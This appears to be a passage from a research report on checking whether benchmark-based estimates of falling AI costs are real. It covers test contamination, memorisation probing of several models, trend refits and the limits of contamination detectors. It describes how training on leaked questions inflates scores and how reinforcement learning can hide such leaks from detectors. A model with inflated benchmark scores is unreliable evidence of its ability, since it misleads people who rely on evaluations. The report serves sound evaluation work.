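OpenAI then checked whether models from three companies had memorised any of the problems. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, recited details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so the experiment does not show whether Gemini 3 Flash had memorised more than the other two.

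Contamination and faulty tests are not known to affect small and large models differently, but there is some reason to expect both to favour large ones. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, larger models gained more from the same number of copies of a benchmark in their training data. A more capable model may also be more likely to guess what a faulty test requires. If so, SWE-bench Verified would understate small models' relative ability, and a trend based on it would understate how fast the cost of AI capability is falling. But a developer can train a small model on many examples from the programs used in the benchmark, which would have the opposite effect.

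OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Using its questioning method, OpenAI found fewer memorised problems there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and found faulty tests there too. GPT-5.4 nano's small deficit on the benchmark is therefore weaker evidence, because problems that no model can pass make the gap between models look smaller than it is.

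In newer tests such as GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the whole result. This avoids narrow automated tests but costs much more per task. Having reviewers grade GPT-5.4 nano and o3 side by side on such tasks, without knowing which model did the work, would be a far better test of whether the two models match than another coding score.

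## Checking whether a measured fall in cost is real

An estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper usually comes with a list of models, their scores and their costs. A reader can run two checks on that list with a spreadsheet. Three other checks need new test results, models that anyone can train further, or people to judge the models' work. Researchers often propose using contamination detectors instead. These look for signs that a model has seen the test questions, but they work badly on reasoning models, which now set many of the trends.

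### Refitting the published data

Scher's leave-one-out test is a good first check. It drops each model on the trend line in turn and refits the line with any models that then join it. If the resulting rates differ widely, the trend depends on one or two models, whose scores and costs should be checked. Epoch AI's trend line for the cost of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond has six models and falls by a factor of about 40 a year. Dropping each model in turn, without looking for replacements, gives factors from about 30 to 85.

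This check finds isolated errors but, as with Scher's estimate, can't detect tuning that most of the models share.

The second check compares the fall in cost at the frontier with the fall among all the other models. For GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found yearly falls of 5.3 and 3.8 times, respectively. The gap could come from luck, tuning or developers' different goals.

Part of the gap comes from having more models to choose from. A reader can estimate this part by fitting the trend for all models, subtracting it from their prices, shuffling what remains among the release dates, and redrawing the frontier. The shuffled data contain no progress, so any fall in the lowest price comes from the growing number of models. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times gives a typical fall to compare with the real gap.

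### Refitting on a fresh or private test

A stronger check is to replace the scores of the models on the line with their results on a test their developers could not prepare for, because it is newer than the models or its owners keep the questions private. The first model's score on the new test becomes the threshold, and the new line shows when cheaper models reached it. If the new line is flatter, the old scores were probably more inflated in later or cheaper models.

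A flatter line can also mean that the new test measures something else. For example, small models are weak at recalling obscure facts, so a private test of such facts would flatten the line even if nobody had tuned a model to the old test. The new test should match the old one in subject, format and difficulty, as GSM1k matched GSM8K. It also needs enough questions, because luck alone can shift a model's score by several points on a 30-problem contest.

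Often nobody has run the right models on a new test. A reader can still ask how much the answer would change if cheap models took longer to catch up than their public scores suggest. Suppose a cheap model matches an expensive one after L months, at 1/R of the cost. If cost falls by a constant factor F each year, it falls by F^(L/12) in L months. Setting this equal to R gives

F = R^(12/L)

If a model matches an earlier one after five months and is 5.5 times cheaper, the implied yearly fall in cost is a factor of 5.5^(12/5), or about 60. If it really took nine months to reach that capability at that cost, the factor is 5.5^(12/9), or about 10. In general, if the lag is s times longer and the cost ratio R stays the same, the yearly factor F becomes F^(1/s).

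Open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. At the midpoints of these ranges, the private lag is 1.8 times the public one, but the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5. The table applies these ratios to three yearly factors: the upper estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a tenfold fall, and the frontier figure for GPQA Diamond.

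| Published yearly factor | Lag 1.3 times longer | 1.8 times longer | 2.5 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

These figures show how sensitive the estimates are but do not correct them. The ratio of 1.8 compares open-weight models with closed ones, not cheap models with expensive ones, and some open-weight models are very large. The public and private benchmarks also covered different subjects. Nobody has measured the equivalent ratio for small or distilled models.

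The formula also stretches the whole period in proportion, which may overcorrect long trends. If inflated scores instead make every trend look four months shorter than it should, a trend measured over two years should have taken 28 months, so F becomes F^(24/28). An F of 60 then falls only to 33, 10 to 7, and 5.3 to 4.2. For a trend measured over five months, an F of 60 would still fall to 10, so this kind of error affects short trends much more.

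### Equal practice

Researchers can check for unequal practice by training the old and new models on the same practice questions before testing them, as in the 56-model study. The cost trend should then start from the cheapest older model that reaches the score after practice. Testing the models on new questions of the same kind can't reveal unequal practice.

This check can overcorrect if the practice questions also teach the subject, so they should teach as little of it as possible. It also requires access to the models' weights, or at least a service for fine-tuning them, so testers can't use it on many of the expensive models at the start of trend lines. For reasoning models, the result can depend heavily on which worked examples the tester chooses.

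### The cost of accepted work

The cost-of-pass counts failed attempts but not the time it takes a buyer to find them. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and the buyer accepts a share p of the results, then

cost per accepted result = (a + v) / p

Suppose an expensive model costs $2 per attempt, a cheap one costs $0.10, and checking each result takes $10 worth of a person's time. If the buyer accepts 50% of the expensive model's results and 40% of the cheap model's, each accepted result costs $24 with the expensive model and $25.25 with the cheap one, including checking. The buyer saves nothing by switching to the cheap model, even though its price per attempt is 20 times lower.

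In this check, both models do the same sample of real tasks, and people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. It catches longer answers, repeated failures and poor work that passes automated tests. The outcome depends on the reviewers, though, so the sample should include human work for comparison, as METR's study of patches did. The cost of human checking can also hide real progress in the models, because wages do not fall when tokens get cheaper. A forecaster who wants to know how fast the technology improves should report a and p separately.

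Even the cost of an attempt can be hard to reconstruct. When an agent works in many steps, much of its input is text from earlier steps that the provider has stored and charges less to process. These cached tokens are a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues had no record of past prices for them, so they used current ones.

### How likelihood tests look for seen questions

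A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can give it a benchmark question and measure how well it predicts the text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where x₁ … xₙ are the tokens of the question. If the model gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. At 10%, it is 10. Training on a text lowers its perplexity, so the tester flags questions whose perplexity is below some threshold.

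Simple, conventional wording also has low perplexity, whether or not the model has seen it, so most likelihood tests add a comparison. Some compare the question's perplexity with that of slightly altered versions, or with the question's compressed size. Others, such as LiRA, use a second model as a reference. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, because a text that is new to the model is likely to contain a few very improbable words.

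Researchers rate such tests by their AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen text from the training data as more familiar than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a study by Duan and colleagues in which likelihood tests did barely better than guessing on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues thought this was because the models had been trained on most texts only about once, and because near-copies make it harder to tell training texts from other texts.

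Some better results come from a flawed comparison. If the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, a program can often tell them apart by their dates and topics without querying the model, so a high AUC is not evidence that the model remembers the seen texts.

Tests based on what a model writes have problems too. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models can complete, word for word, texts they never trained on, so a completion test needs a control. The evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised parts of MATH-500 is convincing mainly because the same models completed no questions from a newer test. Another method is to ask a model questions about a text it may have seen, but in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), newer models answered correctly about both seen and unseen texts, probably by reasoning.

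### Auditing a whole benchmark

Weak evidence that a model was trained on single questions can add up over hundreds of them. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tests three methods that judge a whole dataset. LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood scores to test whether the benchmark looks more familiar to the model than a comparable set it wasn't trained on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another model to write the comparison set. CoDeC adds other examples from the benchmark to the prompt. These examples usually help a model predict unfamiliar data, so if they often lower its confidence, it was probably trained on the benchmark.

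The researchers first ran the methods on four Pythia models, using samples of 2,000 documents, some from the models' training data and some not.

| Method | Correct results out of 32 |
|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 |
| CoDeC | 16 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 |

CoDeC was right half the time only because it flagged every sample. Across all experiments on 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the researchers had unseen documents of exactly the same kind. When they used it to compare two slightly different parts of a benchmark, the difference could produce a false sign of training. An outsider checking a commercial model rarely has a suitable unseen set.

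A result of "no contamination found" may only mean that the benchmark was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of leaked questions that a test can detect:

smallest share ≈ 2.486 / (e · √m)

Here m is the number of questions and e is the average difference between the scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations of the unseen scores. The constant is set for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real leak. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to an e of about 0.36, and an AUC of 0.92 to about 2.

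| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest share at AUC 0.60 | At AUC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | not detectable | 23% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 49% | 9% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 31% | 6% |

With an AUC of 0.60, a test could find no contamination in GPQA Diamond even if nearly half the questions had leaked. These figures are rough. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to plan audits, it gave the wrong sample sizes in all nine cases that passed their validity checks. Simulating the actual test in advance worked better. They also found that exact copies left a stronger signal than paraphrases, which makes soft contamination even harder to detect.

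### Reasoning models

Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models on half the questions in six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. They then tested whether ten contamination detectors could distinguish those questions from the other half.

The first experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. After contaminated distillation, the detector LiRA reached an AUC of 0.89 and a plain likelihood test reached 0.75. The researchers then trained the model briefly with reinforcement learning on clean problems, and LiRA dropped to 0.80 and the likelihood test to 0.61. With more training, several detectors did no better than guessing.

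The model still benefited from the leaked questions, scoring 45.6% on average, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same training without the leak. Ordinary further training on clean examples did not hide the contamination, so the reinforcement learning must have hidden it. Wang and colleagues trace this effect to clipping, the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. A model's correct answers to unseen questions vary more than those to seen questions, and some are very improbable. Clipping reduces the influence of these improbable answers, so training mostly reinforces the typical ones. The model's confidence then rises faster on unseen questions than on seen ones, where it was already high.

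In experiments without clipping, the likelihood test's AUC fell only to 0.73, instead of 0.61, which supports this explanation. Developers of reasoning models routinely use reinforcement learning with clipping, so they could hide a leak without intending to.

The second experiment used models closer to those behind recent cost trends. Wang and colleagues took four distilled reasoning models, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and trained them on leaked questions as a last step. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points. LiRA, the best of the ten detectors, had an average AUC of 0.60, and the others averaged between 0.50 and 0.58.

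The detectors failed because the models had also become more confident on questions they had not seen. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the probabilities of the models' answers rose by about the same amount on the half used in training and the unseen half. An outside tester does not have the written reasoning that the developer used for training, so the detectors had to score answers that the model produced itself, and a reasoning model seldom repeats one particular chain of steps. The models seem to have learned a way of solving such problems that worked equally well on the unseen half, so a detector that looks for a gap between the halves finds none.

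This fits the experiment in which Olmo 3 improved as much on unseen murder mysteries as on seen ones. It also means that a detector can miss an inflated score. If training on leaked questions raises performance on the whole benchmark but not on other tests, removing those questions leaves the score inflated, and only a different test can reveal the inflation.

### Token Probability Deviation

Zhang and colleagues designed a detector for distilled models that needs only the question. A student trained on a question several times tends to begin its answer with tokens that have a probability close to 1. Token Probability Deviation measures how far the tokens fall short of that:

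score = (1/E) · Σᵢ max(0, τ − pᵢ)^a

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the student's answer, and the sum covers the first 300 tokens. E is the number of those tokens with a probability below τ. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and a to 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.99 then adds 0.06 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.66. A low score suggests that the question was in the training data. The method stops at 300 tokens because later ones depend less on the question and more on what the student has already written.

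The highest AUC, 0.96, came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student that the researchers trained at ten times their usual learning rate (the size of each update). Other results for students built on the same model show how much the method depends on how the developer trained them.

| What the tester tried to detect | AUC |
|---|---|
| 800 examples with reasoning by Gemini, five passes | 0.86 |
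| the same with four passes | 0.75 |
| the same with three passes | 0.58 |
| the same with five passes, but with paraphrased questions | 0.62 |
| 800 examples with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, five passes | 0.62 |
| 10,000 examples from a larger mathematics dataset | 0.67 |

The method's AUC on the pretraining data of a Pythia model was 0.42, worse than guessing. DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on about 800,000 examples, two or three times each, so the method would probably reveal little about those models. Zhang and colleagues also did not test it on distilled models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

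Even when the method works well, it produces many false alarms if few questions have leaked. In a trial with a 32-billion-parameter student, where its AUC was 0.92, it caught 81.5% of the seen questions and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the unseen ones. At those rates, if 25 of a benchmark's 500 questions had leaked, a tester would flag about 20 of them and about 45 clean ones. The researchers had also set the threshold using 100 questions whose status they knew, which an outsider would not have. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of unseen questions, the method caught between 9% and 47% of the seen ones, depending on the student and the dataset.

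### What to do with a detector's result

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) shows how a detector's errors carry over into a score recalculated without the flagged questions. Suppose 30% of the questions leaked, and a model solves 90% of those and 60% of the others, for a total of 69%. A detector that catches half the leaked questions and wrongly flags 30% of the clean ones leaves 15 leaked and 49 clean questions out of every 100. The model solves 67% of these, which is still 7 points above its score on clean questions, compared with 9 points before the removal.

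The real error could be in either direction. Likelihood tests tend to flag questions the model is confident about, which are often the easier ones. Removing them would lower the score of even a model that had never seen the test.

A contamination detector is most useful when it gives a positive result with a good control, such as when a model exactly completes items from an old test but none from a new one. Such a result is a strong reason to refit the trend without the affected benchmark. A negative result should hardly change a reader's view of a trend, especially if the trend is based on reasoning models.

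| Check | What it can reveal | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop each model in turn | a rate that depends on one or two models | scores, costs and release dates for the models on and near the line |
| Compare the frontier with all models | selection of lucky or tuned models | the same data for models that never reached the frontier |
| Refit on a fresh or private test | leaked questions and tuning to the benchmark | new scores for the models on the line, from a test of the same subject and difficulty |
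| Give old and new models equal practice | unequal training on the test task | models open to fine-tuning, practice questions and computing time |
| Price each accepted result | longer answers, failed attempts and poor work | records of all tokens used, prices at the time, and reviewers who do not know which model did the work |
| Run a contamination detector | exposure to particular questions | usually token probabilities, and similar questions that the model has certainly not seen |
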